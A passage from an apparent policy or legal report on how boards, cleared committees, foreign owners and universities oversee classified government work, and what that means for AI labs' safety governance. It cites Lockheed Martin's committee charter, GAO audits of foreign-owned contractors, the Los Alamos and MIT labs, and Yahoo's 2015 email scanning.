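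The argument has several weaknesses. Directors have wide discretion over the design of a reporting system. The government decides who gets a clearance, so a board may try to create a channel and fail, and the cases protect directors who try. The chair and the chief executive need clearances by default, so it is difficult to show that the board had no channel at all. The distinction between legal compliance and business risk also weakens the shareholders' case, unless the classified model was breaking some law.

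A board that deliberately took on classified work and never considered how to oversee it could still face legal trouble, especially if its cleared chair had no instructions to watch for safety problems. A board would almost certainly be safe if it had asked the government to clear two technically qualified directors, been refused, and recorded what it did instead. Most boards will fall between these two examples, and the cases don't show how a judge would rule on them.

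*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. This would settle whether a lab needs such a committee, but it wouldn't give the members access to a classified program, because state law can't grant federal clearances.

These are predictions from cases about ice cream, aircraft and payments to doctors. *Marchand* and the 2021 Boeing ruling decided only that the suits could continue, so neither established what the directors should have done. The lack of cases about classified work is weak evidence that boards are handling it well, because shareholders can't easily sue over a failure they have no way to discover.

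### Public benefit corporations and charities

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute protects a director's informed and disinterested balancing decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

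A director excluded from classified information has trouble meeting the requirement to be "informed". The people a classified system affects might include civilians it misidentifies as targets, but the director may not know that the system selects targets. The board can still balance competing interests by setting general limits, such as a ban on choosing targets, but checking that the company has followed them requires classified information.

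Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce this balancing duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it would have to leave out classified work or mention it only in general terms.

Unlike ordinary directors, the directors of a nonprofit parent serve a charity's purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its purpose and protect its assets. If that purpose is to make AI safe and beneficial, the directors don't have to trade safety off against profits for shareholders. They therefore have more reason than ordinary directors to ask about a lab's classified work, but the parent may have excluded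 itself from access to it.

A parent company can normally learn a lot through a representative on its subsidiary's board. Laster notes that when everyone understands a director to be a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. But even a cleared representative can't pass classified information to an uncleared parent.

State attorneys general enforce the duties of charities, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated terms with OpenAI over its restructuring. But their office doesn't automatically give them access to classified federal information, so they could know as little about a classified program as the charity's directors do.

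### Securities law

Companies with publicly traded shares have to keep accurate accounts and file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law makes two exceptions for national security.

Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act lifts the requirements for accurate books and internal accounting controls when a company is cooperating with a federal agency on a national security matter. The agency's head must issue a specific written directive under presidential authority and set out the facts that justify it. The directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send Congress's intelligence committees an annual summary. The exception doesn't cover fraud or a director's duties under state law.

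SEC Rule 0-6 keeps classified information out of public filings. The company must first submit the material to the responsible agency, then file the agency's statement that the information is classified or that a decision on its classification is pending. The rule doesn't permit false statements about the rest of the business.

A majority of a public company's directors must sign its annual report, so excluded directors may sign one without being able to judge whether its omissions matter. They must trust the officers who prepared it. Shareholders learn even less. Verstein found 32 filings, from seven companies, that clearly mentioned the government's security agreements with foreign-owned contractors, although about 400 companies had such agreements. Many of those companies weren't publicly traded, which explains part of the gap.

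### Why a court might never decide

A shareholder who sues directors on the company's behalf must usually show that the board itself couldn't judge the claim impartially, and must plead detailed facts about each director. In the 2026 Boeing case, the shareholders had first obtained internal company records and quoted dozens of board reports, but they still lost. A shareholder of an AI lab couldn't obtain the classified equivalents.

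Excluding directors can make the suit even harder. If the shareholder claims that the company ignored warnings inside a secret program, the excluded directors never saw those warnings and face little risk of liability. When they form a majority, a court will probably dismiss the case because it will find that the board can judge the claim fairly. The shareholder would do better to sue the whole board for having no reporting system, since that claim also covers the excluded directors.

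The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The privilege belongs to the government, so a lab can't claim it, but the government can intervene in a suit between private parties to claim it. It did so when five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for allegedly helping the CIA fly prisoners to places where they were tortured. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed that case by six votes to five, even though much of the story was already public.

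Secrets can block a defense as well as a claim. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two contractors argued that the Navy had caused delays to a stealth aircraft by withholding secret knowledge they needed. The Supreme Court held that no court could test this defense without exposing secrets, and it left both sides where they were before the suit. In a shareholder suit, directors would pay nothing if the court took the same approach.

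The privilege is less of an obstacle in disputes about the reporting system. A judge could decide from unclassified minutes whether a lab's board ever discussed a cleared committee or asked the government to clear anyone. A dispute over what the committee should have done after seeing a dangerous model would probably never reach trial.

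## Cleared board committees at defense contractors

Several large defense contractors have a cleared committee, a small group of directors who can see classified business and review it for the full board. The companies publish the committees' charters, which set out the rules on membership, subjects and reporting, but they do not publish the minutes. A charter therefore shows what the directors may do, but not how well they do it.

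### Lockheed Martin's committee

Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 fighter, calls its cleared board committee the Classified Business and Security Committee. The *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026), as amended on October 9, requires at least three members, all of them directors with suitable clearances. They must be independent under New York Stock Exchange standards, and none can be an officer or employee of the company. The full board elects the members and can remove them at any time.

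At least one member of the classified committee must also sit on the audit committee, presumably because losses on a secret program still have to appear in the public accounts. Patricia Yarrington, a former chief financial officer of Chevron, sits on both committees and chairs the audit committee. The other two audit members named in Lockheed Martin's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) don't sit on the classified committee. They probably depend on Yarrington to tell them, as far as secrecy allows, when a classified program could cause losses.

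The committee reviews the strategy, operations and finances of Lockheed's classified work. It also reviews the security of staff, buildings, networks and suppliers, and the results of government security inspections. The only problems on particular programs that the charter mentions are those that create "material financial risk exposures". The committee would have to consider a fault that endangered people but cost little as part of its general review of operations.

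The committee must also assess how AI, autonomy and advanced computing affect "classified programs and customer requirements". This clause may only put an existing practice in writing, because Lockheed Martin told shareholders in March 2026 that it already discussed AI risks on classified programs with the committee. The wording is vague and could cover whether a model that identifies targets is reliable, or only whether the Air Force will soon want more software in its aircraft.

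The committee can investigate anything within its remit and hire advisers at the company's expense. It must meet at least twice a year, partly without management. In 2025 it met three times, while the full board met six times. Boeing's aerospace safety committee met about nine times a year in the period that the 2026 Boeing ruling covered. Three meetings a year might be enough for an aircraft that takes a decade to build, but would be few for an AI model that its developer updates every couple of months.

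The charter does not give the committee power to approve a classified contract in advance or stop one, though the board could delegate those powers. The committee must report all its actions at the next board meeting, within the limits of classification, and the board can usually revise them. Directors without clearances can therefore overrule a decision without being allowed to hear the reasons for it. For example, if the committee wanted to delay a program after a failed test, it might be able to tell the board what the delay would cost but not what had failed. Most directors would probably defer to the committee in such a case.

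### What Lockheed's compartment clause leaves unseen

Under Lockheed Martin's charter, the company will ask the government to admit committee members to a compartmented program when the committee needs access to perform its duties. Members do not have to "routinely acquire and maintain continuous access".

This compromise is sensible in some ways. Officials would have trouble justifying permanent access for four part-time directors who might look at a program once a year. A promise to request access is also more than most of the other published charters contain.

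But somebody first has to realize that the committee needs access, and the charter doesn't specify who. For an unacknowledged program, that person would have to be an executive who already has access to it, and who might be responsible for the problem. The government could also refuse a request for access.

Occasional access also makes it hard for a director to follow a program over time. For example, a director who gains access in June to look into a failed test won't have seen the two years of optimistic reports that came before it. If the access then lapses, the director can't check in December whether the repair worked.

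Members might also have access to different programs, which would prevent them from discussing some of their work even with each other. The charter allows a subcommittee of one, so a single director with access could act for the whole committee. The committee's work could then continue, but no other director could check that person's judgment.

### How other contractors arrange it

The published charters of four other contractors vary a great deal. Boeing's *Special Programs Committee Charter* (2024) is similar to Lockheed's but requires only two members to be independent. Boeing evidently thought it might run short of cleared directors despite its size, because the charter also allows the committee to operate with fewer than three members if fewer than three willing directors hold the right clearances.

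RTX, which makes missiles and jet engines, goes furthest on safety. Under its *Special Activities Committee Charter* (2025), the cleared committee helps the board's governance committee oversee the safety of classified products. This addresses the problem that the directors responsible for safety may lack clearances, while the cleared directors have other responsibilities. However, the cleared committee helps only "as required", and the governance committee may not know when to ask.

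Lockheed Martin's governance committee oversees product safety, and the classified committee's charter doesn't require the two committees to share a member. Gen. Joseph Dunford sat on both until he left the board in 2026. Thomas Falk, the lead independent director, chairs the governance committee and is an ex officio member of every other committee. But the company doesn't list him among the classified committee's members, so he may not have the clearances to hear its discussions.

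RTX's committee also reviews "strategic pursuits" that carry unusual risks. These appear to include contracts the company is still trying to win, so a director could object before the company commits.

Cubic, a smaller contractor, had weaker membership rules for its former *Classified Business Oversight Committee*. Executives could hold up to a third of the seats, although the chair had to be an independent director. Cubic said only that clearances "may be necessary or desirable". It acknowledged that government restrictions could keep members out of compartmented programs, but did not promise to request access for them.

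Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which runs computer systems for the government, has moved oversight of its classified business from one board committee to another. In 2024, its *Risk Oversight Committee Charter* had a short list of duties on classified business. By June 2026, its *Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee Charter* covered the subject in one line. Neither charter required any member to hold a clearance, though some may have held one.

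In March 2025, SAIC's board assigned classified business to its nominating committee and AI risk to a separate technology committee, according to *Katharina McFarland*, Fintool's automated profile of an SAIC director. If an AI lab did the same, the directors who best understood its models might not review their classified use.

| Company | Members | Clearance rule | Main subjects | Compartmented programs | Reports to the board |
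|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | At least three independent directors, one from the audit committee | All members | Strategy, finances, risk, security, suppliers, effects of AI | Company requests access when needed; members need not hold it continuously | All actions, at the next meeting, within classification limits |
| Boeing | Normally at least three directors, two of them independent | All members | Strategy, finances, risk, staffing, internal controls | No provision | Recommendations, in a form that protects secrets |
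| RTX | No minimum number or independence rule | All members, as the relevant agency requires | Risky programs and pursuits, product safety and cybersecurity, technology gaps | No separate provision | Reports and recommendations when appropriate |
| Cubic (former committee) | At least two-thirds directors, the rest executives; independent chair | "Necessary or desirable" | Strategy, finances, operational and reputational risk | Notes that government rules may limit access | Regular reports from the chair |
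| SAIC (2026) | At least three independent directors | None | Classified business, without detail | No provision | Regular reports from the chair |

### How customers use the product

None of these charters assigns a committee to review how customers use what the company supplies. The closest provisions are on reputational risk, at RTX and Cubic. Cubic's committee could review classified programs with special reputational risks and receive management's reports on individual projects. A director could have used this authority to ask whether a customer was using a surveillance system against peaceful protesters, since the company would suffer if this became public.

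Reputational risk is a poor substitute for a direct check because it depends on the public finding out. The better the government keeps a secret, the smaller the risk to the company's reputation, so the most secret uses might get the least attention.

The omission is understandable for a company that makes missiles, because the government decides when to fire them and few people expect the manufacturer to have a say. Lockheed Martin does have a human rights policy and reviews proposed contracts against its own standards. For sales abroad, it relies heavily on the government, which approves its military exports and reviews how foreign buyers use products sold through the government-run sales program. Lockheed describes no similar check on how the US military uses its products.

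An AI company that sets limits on military use needs someone to check whether the customer is respecting them. Copying Lockheed's charter wouldn't assign that job to anyone.

### Lockheed's losses on classified programs

Outsiders can rarely judge whether a cleared committee works. They can partly judge Lockheed's because several of the company's classified programs lost so much money that it had to disclose the amounts.

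In October 2024, Lockheed Martin announced an $80 million loss on a classified program in Aeronautics, its aircraft division. Classified programs cost the company $1.7 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and $2.0 billion over the full year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* (2025). In July 2025, the company reported a further loss of $950 million on the Aeronautics program (Lockheed Martin, 2025). Together, the 2024 losses and this charge total nearly $3 billion.

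The $950 million was a *reach-forward loss*. A company that expects to lose money on a contract records the whole expected loss at once, including costs it hasn't yet paid. Such a charge shows that the forecast got worse during the quarter, but the underlying problems may be much older. Lockheed Martin blamed design, integration and testing problems that had continued from the previous year. It had just finished a comprehensive review of the program and changed its testing approach and schedule afterward.

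The program had a fixed price, Breaking Defense reported, so Lockheed couldn't simply pass the extra costs on to the government. Chief executive Jim Taiclet told investors that the program team "discovered new insights in the quarter" (Montalbano, 2025, *Lockheed takes $950M loss on classified program in second quarter*). The share price fell almost 11% that day, its steepest drop since October 2021, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025). Other charges contributed to the bad news, including $570 million on an unclassified Canadian helicopter program.

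When the board or its classified committee first heard of the problems does not appear to be public, but the committee's listed priorities for 2025 included the financial and operational risks of classified programs. The chief operating officer and chief financial officer also report to the directors at every board meeting.

Shareholders have sued twice. *Legal Proceedings, Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Lockheed's annual report, describes both cases:

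- **A proposed class action**, filed in New York in July 2025, accuses the company and senior managers of misleading investors about classified programs and the F-35. It covers people who bought shares between January 2024 and July 2025.
- **A suit on the company's behalf**, filed in Maryland in September 2025, names current and former directors as well as managers. Its claims include breach of fiduciary duty and gross mismanagement.

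The second suit also alleges that Lockheed misled shareholders when it asked them to re-elect directors in 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Both cases were pending in January 2026, and Lockheed expected neither to have a material effect on its finances. Because Lockheed is a Maryland corporation, the second suit wouldn't directly test Delaware's duty of oversight.

The losses alone don't prove that the committee failed. Building an advanced aircraft for a fixed price is risky even when everyone does their job, and a board may knowingly accept a likely loss to win work it considers important. The Canadian helicopter program, which didn't need a cleared committee, also lost money. The committee's members may also have spotted the trouble early and pressed for changes that kept the losses from growing.

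The timing of Lockheed's review is more troubling. The company announced losses on classified programs in October 2024, January 2025 and July 2025, and completed its comprehensive review only shortly before the third announcement. Bloomberg Government attributes a sweeping review to Evan Scott, who became chief financial officer in April 2025. A committee responsible for classified financial risk could have demanded a review after the first large loss, and may have done so in private. A court judging the committee's performance would need to know when the warnings reached its members, what they asked for and how management responded.

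Even a clear verdict on the finances would be limited evidence about safety. The aircraft's costs eventually appeared in Lockheed's accounts, so shareholders could sue over them while the program stayed secret. An AI model on a classified network could be on time, within budget and dangerously unreliable, and the accounts would not reveal the problem.

### Former officials as members

Contractors often fill cleared seats with people who used to work for the customer. Heather Wilson, who chairs Lockheed's committee, was Secretary of the Air Force from 2017 to 2019. John Aquilino, another member, commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific and joined the board in 2024, the year he retired from the Navy. John Richardson, a former head of the Navy, was chairing Boeing's Special Programs Committee in 2021, and Boeing (2021) announced that he would continue.

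Defense contractors choose retired senior officers for these committees partly for convenience. A recently retired admiral has held high-level clearances for years, and officials may find it easier to approve someone they know. Lockheed Martin says finding suitable directors takes time, in part because it wants some with security credentials and knowledge of its main customers.

Former officials' experience can also make them better overseers. As a member of Congress, Wilson sat on the House Intelligence Committee, which supervises secret programs from outside the agencies that run them. Richardson directed the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, according to Boeing's *Corporate Governance*. Someone who has been responsible for submarine reactors may be quicker than most executives to ask what happens when a safety system fails. Former officials may also know whom to call in the Pentagon and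 be taken seriously there.

The stock exchange's standard of independence covers a director's ties to the company, but not to the customer. A retired commander may be willing to challenge Lockheed's managers over a late aircraft but reluctant to question how former colleagues use it. Some former officials might also have to review programs they approved while in government.

Directors' pay could add to that reluctance. Lockheed pays its outside directors $170,000 a year in cash and the same amount in stock units, and expects each to build up a holding worth five times the cash payment, or $850,000. All the outside directors share this financial interest in the company's success, but a cleared director may be the only one who knows of a reason to give up a profitable classified contract.

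A distinguished career may not be enough either. In a white paper on the cleared outside directors of foreign-owned contractors, the Defense Security Service (DSS) praised their backgrounds and commitment to the country but warned that their roles "cannot remain static" as threats changed.

Companies can also choose people who aren't former officials. Half of Lockheed's current committee, Yarrington and John Donovan, comes from business. Donovan was AT&T's chief technology officer and later chaired a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security. A board that wants a cleared director who understands AI could look for someone with a similar career, or ask the government to clear a technical expert who has never held public office. Clearing such an expert would probably take longer, and the government could refuse, but the committee would gain at least one member who could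 read a model's test results without relying on the managers who produced them.

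## How foreign owners, universities and nonprofits govern classified work they own

At a contractor like Lockheed, directors without access to classified work at least sit on the same board as those who have it. Some owners are further removed from the work. A British company can own an American defense contractor and never learn what many of its programs are, and a university can run a weapons laboratory whose work most of its trustees can't see. A trust or charity above an AI lab could be in a similar position, because it would choose or fund the lab's leaders and then have to rely on them.

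### Five arrangements for foreign owners

US rules treat a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest could use its power over the company to gain access to secrets or harm the performance of a classified contract. Such a company can't get a facility clearance until the government accepts a plan to deal with that influence. If it already has a clearance, it loses it if it won't agree to a plan.

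Section 117.11 of the Code of Federal Regulations describes five standard arrangements for foreign shareholders. The table lists them from least to most strict, with typical board numbers from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*. An *outside director* is a cleared US citizen with no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. An *inside director* represents the foreign owner and has no access to classified information.

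| Arrangement | When it applies | Who sits on the board | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director | The existing directors | Its shares and votes |
| Security control agreement | The foreign shareholder can name a director but doesn't control the company | At least one outside director, alongside the shareholder's representative and others | A voice on the board |
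| Special security agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, one or two inside directors | A minority of seats and most rights of ownership |
| Proxy agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Three cleared proxy holders and anyone they elect | Legal title, profits and approval of a few major decisions |
| Voting trust | The foreign owner controls the company | Three cleared trustees and anyone they elect | Profits and approval of the same decisions |

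The two mildest arrangements suit minority shareholders. DCSA's examples are a British investor with 10% of the voting stock and no right to a board seat, and a Danish corporation whose 25% stake comes with a seat. In the British case, the board would pass a resolution that names the investor and certifies that he won't have access to classified information, then confirm every year that the resolution was still working.

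Under a special security agreement, the owner's representatives on the board can debate budgets, products and strategy, but they can't hold a majority. In return, the company loses automatic access to the most sensitive information, including Top Secret material, SCI and SAPs. Access then usually requires a *national interest determination*, a government finding that it would be consistent with national security, although some companies are exempt.

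A proxy agreement or voting trust removes the owner from nearly all decisions. Three cleared citizens take over the owner's votes, join the board and run the company with "complete freedom to act independently". Under a voting trust they also take legal title to the shares. Neither arrangement limits the company's access to secrets. The owner typically keeps the right to approve five kinds of decision:

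- selling the company or a large part of its assets
- pledging its assets or stock to a lender
- merging or reorganizing
- dissolving the company
- filing for bankruptcy

Foreign owners therefore face a trade-off: the more influence they give up, the more secrets their company can hold.

### The Government Security Committee

Every company under one of the four stricter arrangements must have a permanent board committee called the Government Security Committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, plus any company officers on the board who hold clearances, but inside directors can't join.

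The committee makes sure that the company protects classified information and that any violations are promptly investigated and reported. The facility security officer attends its meetings and works under its authority. Management needs the committee chair's agreement to appoint or replace that officer. The supervising agency meets with the committee at least once a year to review how the arrangement is working. The chair files an annual report on any violations, even accidental ones, and on changes in ownership and key personnel.

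Much of this could be useful for AI safety. A lab could apply the same rule to its head of safety, so that the chief executive couldn't dismiss that person unilaterally. It could also report its safety failures every year to someone outside the company.

The committee's job, however, is to protect secrets. Its duties under the regulation don't include judging whether a classified product works or whether the company should make it. Proxy holders and trustees would still face those questions because they govern the whole company. Outside directors might raise them at a full board meeting, but only as far as secrecy allowed.

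### BAE Systems

BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems plc, operates under a special security agreement. It had sales of $18.6 billion in 2025 and employs nearly 41,500 people. According to BAE Systems' *Outside Directors*, the subsidiary's board has five outside directors, three officers and two inside directors.

The outside directors are all former senior officials. They include Jonathan Greenert, a former head of the Navy who chairs the board, and Gina Haspel, a former director of the CIA. The inside directors are the British parent's chief executive, Charles Woodburn, and its finance chief, Brad Greve, who hold two of the ten seats on the American company's board.

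A chief executive of the parent company told the Economic Club that the group's British members "get to see the financial results" but that many technologies, products and programs "are not visible to us". Financial results may be enough for a commercial owner, which mainly needs to know whether its subsidiary is making money, but they would be far less useful to a charity whose purpose is to make AI safe.

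Tom Arseneault, who runs the American company, also sits on the parent's board. He presumably cannot tell the other directors about parts of his own business.

In *American-British Security in an Insecure World*, Turner (2006) called BAE's record of keeping American secrets "immaculate". He was BAE's chief executive at the time, and was also arguing for Britain and the United States to share more technology. BAE Systems' *United States Suppliers* describes a long history of successful compliance. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because the security committee's annual reports go to the government.

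### What government auditors found

The most detailed evidence of how these arrangements work in practice is an old report, *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress. Fifty-four foreign-owned companies with voting trusts, proxy agreements or special security agreements held 657 classified contracts, worth $5.4 billion, in 1994. The auditors examined 13 companies with these arrangements and one with an unusual agreement of its own. They interviewed managers and trustees, and read minutes, visitor logs and telephone bills.

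The trustees, proxy holders and outside directors whom the government had approved to protect its secrets did little at most of the 14 companies. They seemed to be actively involved in both management and security at only two. The positions paid $1,500 to $75,000 a year, usually for four meetings. When officials suggested closer monitoring at two companies, some of the trustees refused, saying that they had held important positions in government and industry and that such detailed oversight wasn't their role. Retired admirals might also refuse if an AI lab appointed them to its cleared seats.

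Some companies were much less independent than their agreements required:

- At one proxy company, the board hadn't met in person for four years. The foreign parent picked the chief executive, and the proxy holders approved the choice after asking about the person's background.
- At another, the owner rejected the strategic plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan promised more collaboration with the parent.
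- A third owed its foreign owner more than the whole company was worth.

An outsider who read only the agreements would have concluded that the proxy holders ran all three companies.

Money also affected the proxy holders. One was his company's part-time chief executive and earned about $272,000 a year for an average of eight days' work a month. Proxy holders were paid $50,000 for that role. When investigators looked into possible violations at that company, its proxy holders refused to let them interview employees without a supervisor present. The proxy holders said their duty to the company required this, but a senior Pentagon official found that the refusal broke the company's agreement with the government.

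In a more encouraging case, a company's president refused to let a security officer introduce a new procedure. The officer went to the outside directors, who ordered the change and let managers believe the directors had thought of it. GAO warned that a less confident officer might never have asked for help. A head of safety at an AI lab might need the same kind of help from outside directors.

The owner's power to dismiss people could discourage such complaints. Under one special security agreement, the foreign owner replaced two presidents in a row. The first said he had lost his job for trying to enforce the agreement. The owner blamed poor business results in both cases, and the outside directors agreed. The government later changed its standard wording to require official approval before an owner could remove a director.

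Companies with special security agreements weren't normally supposed to do Top Secret or compartmented work, but 12 of the 33 companies were doing work at those or similarly restricted levels, on at least 47 contracts. Since 1991, the rules had required a separate national interest determination for each new contract, but the auditors found only one determination. Officials said the other contracts were older or continued older work.

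The 14 companies in the audit weren't a random sample, and the auditors didn't try to find out whether any secrets had leaked. The Defense Department agreed that some trustees should do more but disputed the finding that most did little. The auditors also said they might not know about every foreign-owned company doing highly classified work. Officials couldn't acknowledge some contracts to people without access, which can include Congress's auditors as well as a company's owners.

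Later audits looked mainly at the government's supervision. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) found that the supervising agency, then the Defense Security Service, relied on companies to report their foreign ties and didn't know how many were operating under protective arrangements. One contractor had a foreign national on its board for 15 months before the auditors discovered it. Another apparently kept its access to classified information for at least six months after a foreign company bought it, with no protection in place. The Defense Department said its process was adequate, rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and accepted part of the other.

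The latest audit, GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), covers all cleared contractors but has little on foreign-owned ones. In 2023, DCSA estimated that it had the resources to carry out required oversight for only 25% to 30% of the companies it supervised. It completed 3,618 security reviews that year and 4,634 in 2025, when it had more staff. DCSA's guidance lists foreign-owned facilities that go more than 18 months without a review as a key risk.

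DCSA now offers training for trustees and directors at foreign-owned companies, and the current regulation puts the security officer under the authority of the company's Government Security Committee. These changes address some of the problems from the 1990s. None of the audits shows whether today's trustees are more active, so having a committee is weak evidence of close oversight.

### Why a safety trust is different

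The government worries that a foreign parent will steal secrets or interfere with a contract, so the FOCI rules put people it trusts between the parent and the classified work. A safety trust, by contrast, is meant to add a check on the company. Its supporters want the trustees, or directors the trustees choose, to be able to object to what the company is doing, which may include work the government wants.

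Foreign owners generally select the outside directors and proxy holders, but the government must approve them. If the government also had to approve an AI lab's safety trustees, it could reject anyone who seemed likely to refuse classified work.

The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) require proxy holders, trustees and outside directors to be eligible for access up to the level of the company's facility clearance, so the government has to process them for clearance if it wants the company's work. No similar rule exists for safety trustees. Most American-owned labs can use the FOCI rules as a model, but the rules give them no right to such an arrangement.

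The rules show that the government can work with divided control. A foreign parent with no access to secrets can keep the right to approve a merger or sale while cleared people run the classified business. An AI lab's trust or parent charity could reasonably ask to keep similar powers. But the five powers that the regulation reserves for the owner all concern the company's structure, and none lets the owner stop a particular classified project because it considers the project dangerous.

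The unusual company in the 1996 audit came closer to giving outsiders a veto over its work. Foreign investors owned 49% of this aerospace business and appointed four of its ten directors. Any of the four could block 16 kinds of decision, including the annual budget, the strategic plan and some new products. The supervising agency wanted stronger protection, but senior Pentagon officials allowed the company to do highly classified work. In 1992 the government added a requirement that approved outside members of the company's security committee attend any board meeting where the foreign directors wanted to use their vetoes.

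This precedent helps a lab whose safety committee has a veto, because it suggests that officials can sometimes accept a veto over a contractor's general business if people they trust are present when someone uses it. But it is a single negotiated exception from more than thirty years ago, and those vetoes protected the investors' money rather than the public.

### The University of California and the weapons laboratories

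Universities are a better comparison than foreign-owned companies in one respect, because the government had no general reason to treat university trustees as a foreign threat. Most trustees still couldn't see the classified work.

The University of California began operating Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, in 1943. Robert Underhill, the secretary and treasurer of the university's governing board, negotiated the contract without at first being told what the laboratory was for. In 1952 the university also took on Livermore, a second weapons laboratory. The government owned both sites and decided which weapons it wanted from them.

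The regents, who made up the university's governing board, could appoint the laboratories' directors with the government's agreement and decide whether to renew the contracts, but they generally couldn't examine the weapons work. The board has passed resolutions that name a small group of senior officials for clearances and exclude the other regents from access. The regents could therefore end the university's role much more easily than they could object to a particular warhead. In 1990 most of the faculty who voted in a university-wide poll wanted to give up the laboratories, but the regents kept them.

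A dispute at Livermore in the 1980s shows how hard it was to get a technical warning to anyone at the university who could judge it. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons design program, believed that the physicist Edward Teller was exaggerating progress on a secret X-ray laser in letters to senior officials in Washington. The laboratory's director stopped Woodruff from sending corrections. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985 and later filed a grievance with the university, but the grievance procedure was better suited to reviewing how the laboratory had treated him than to determining whether the laser worked.

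Reform came mostly for managerial reasons. After purchasing abuses and security failures at Los Alamos, the Energy Department announced in 2003 that it would open the contract to competition for the first time. The university kept a share of the work by forming a company with the engineering firm Bechtel and other partners. That company, which had its own board, took over Los Alamos in 2006, and a similar one took over Livermore in 2007. The change gave industrial managers more influence, but it wasn't designed to help the regents judge the weapons.

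### Johns Hopkins and MIT

Johns Hopkins University has kept its Applied Physics Laboratory, which does classified research for the military, but separated it from the rest of the university. The university keeps such research off its academic campuses. In 2009 it turned the laboratory from a division of the university into a wholly owned limited liability company with its own board of managers.

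The university's trustees can still influence the laboratory through ownership and set broad policies for it. The legal structure alone doesn't show which trustees have clearances, or whether the board of managers has ever refused a project because it was dangerous. An AI lab's parent charity could adopt the same structure and still learn very little about the lab's classified work.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory after students and some faculty members protested against it in 1969. The laboratory had designed the guidance system for the Apollo moon missions and was working on guidance for Poseidon, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a review panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school. The panel recommended that MIT keep the laboratory, move it toward civilian research and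 set up a standing committee to review its projects. That committee would have had a role much like the one some people want for safety committees at AI labs.

Johnson announced in 1970 that MIT would separate from the laboratory after all. Civilian money was scarce, so tight limits on weapons work would have threatened the laboratory's survival. The laboratory was renamed after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and became an independent nonprofit in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which also does classified research for the military.

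The protesters didn't need clearances to make their case. They knew that the laboratory was helping to aim nuclear missiles, and details of the guidance system would probably have changed few minds. An AI lab's trustees could likewise reject weapons work in general without seeing any classified documents.

After the separation, Draper Laboratory continued to design missile guidance, and MIT could no longer use an owner's power to restrain the work. Draper's board now includes Betty Sapp, who used to run the agency that operates America's spy satellites and is also an outside director of BAE Systems.

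## Cases in which directors, executives or security staff were kept out

A foreign parent company or a university's regents know in advance that they won't see classified work, because an agreement or a board resolution excludes them. At technology companies, people responsible for security, finance or engineering have sometimes found out only afterward that colleagues were doing sensitive government work without them. The public record is detailed enough to reconstruct what happened at Yahoo, Qwest, Google and Microsoft. None of these cases is known to have involved a special access program.

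### Yahoo, 2015

In 2015 Yahoo secretly built a program to search all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters that US intelligence officials wanted, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail Users* (2016). Reuters relied on two former employees and a third person who knew of the events. Yahoo's legal team received the demand as a classified directive, on behalf of the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI. A company can decline a defense contract, but it must obey a directive like this or challenge it in a secret court.

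Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and general counsel, Ron Bell, asked the company's email engineers to write the program without involving the security team or telling its chief, Alex Stamos. Reuters didn't report whether Stamos had a clearance, or whether the directive restricted whom Yahoo could tell. But Yahoo had told its engineers enough to build the program, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why nobody asked the security team to check it.

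The security team found the software in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. When Stamos learned that Mayer had authorized it, he resigned. He told his staff that he had been left out of a decision that hurt users' security. He also said a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. If he was right, leaving out the security team made the system less safe, whatever the merits of the surveillance. Stamos didn't mention this when he announced his move to Facebook that June, and the public didn't learn of the program for another sixteen months.

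Yahoo first responded that it was a law-abiding company. A day later it called the Reuters article misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". This present-tense denial didn't rule out a program that Yahoo had since removed. The New York Times then reported that Yahoo had adapted an existing filter for spam and child abuse images to obey a secret court order. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that people were questioning the accuracy of the whole Reuters report. Bell later asked the Director of National Intelligence to declassify any such order so that Yahoo could explain itself.

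Mayer and other executives complied with the directive partly because they expected to lose if they challenged it. Yahoo had already lost a challenge, begun in 2007, to an earlier surveillance demand. Some employees thought the company could have won this time. Outside lawyers were also divided. Some thought Yahoo could have objected to the breadth of the search or to having to write special software, while others thought a court could lawfully order it. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union called Yahoo's failure to challenge the directive "deeply disappointing", DW reported.

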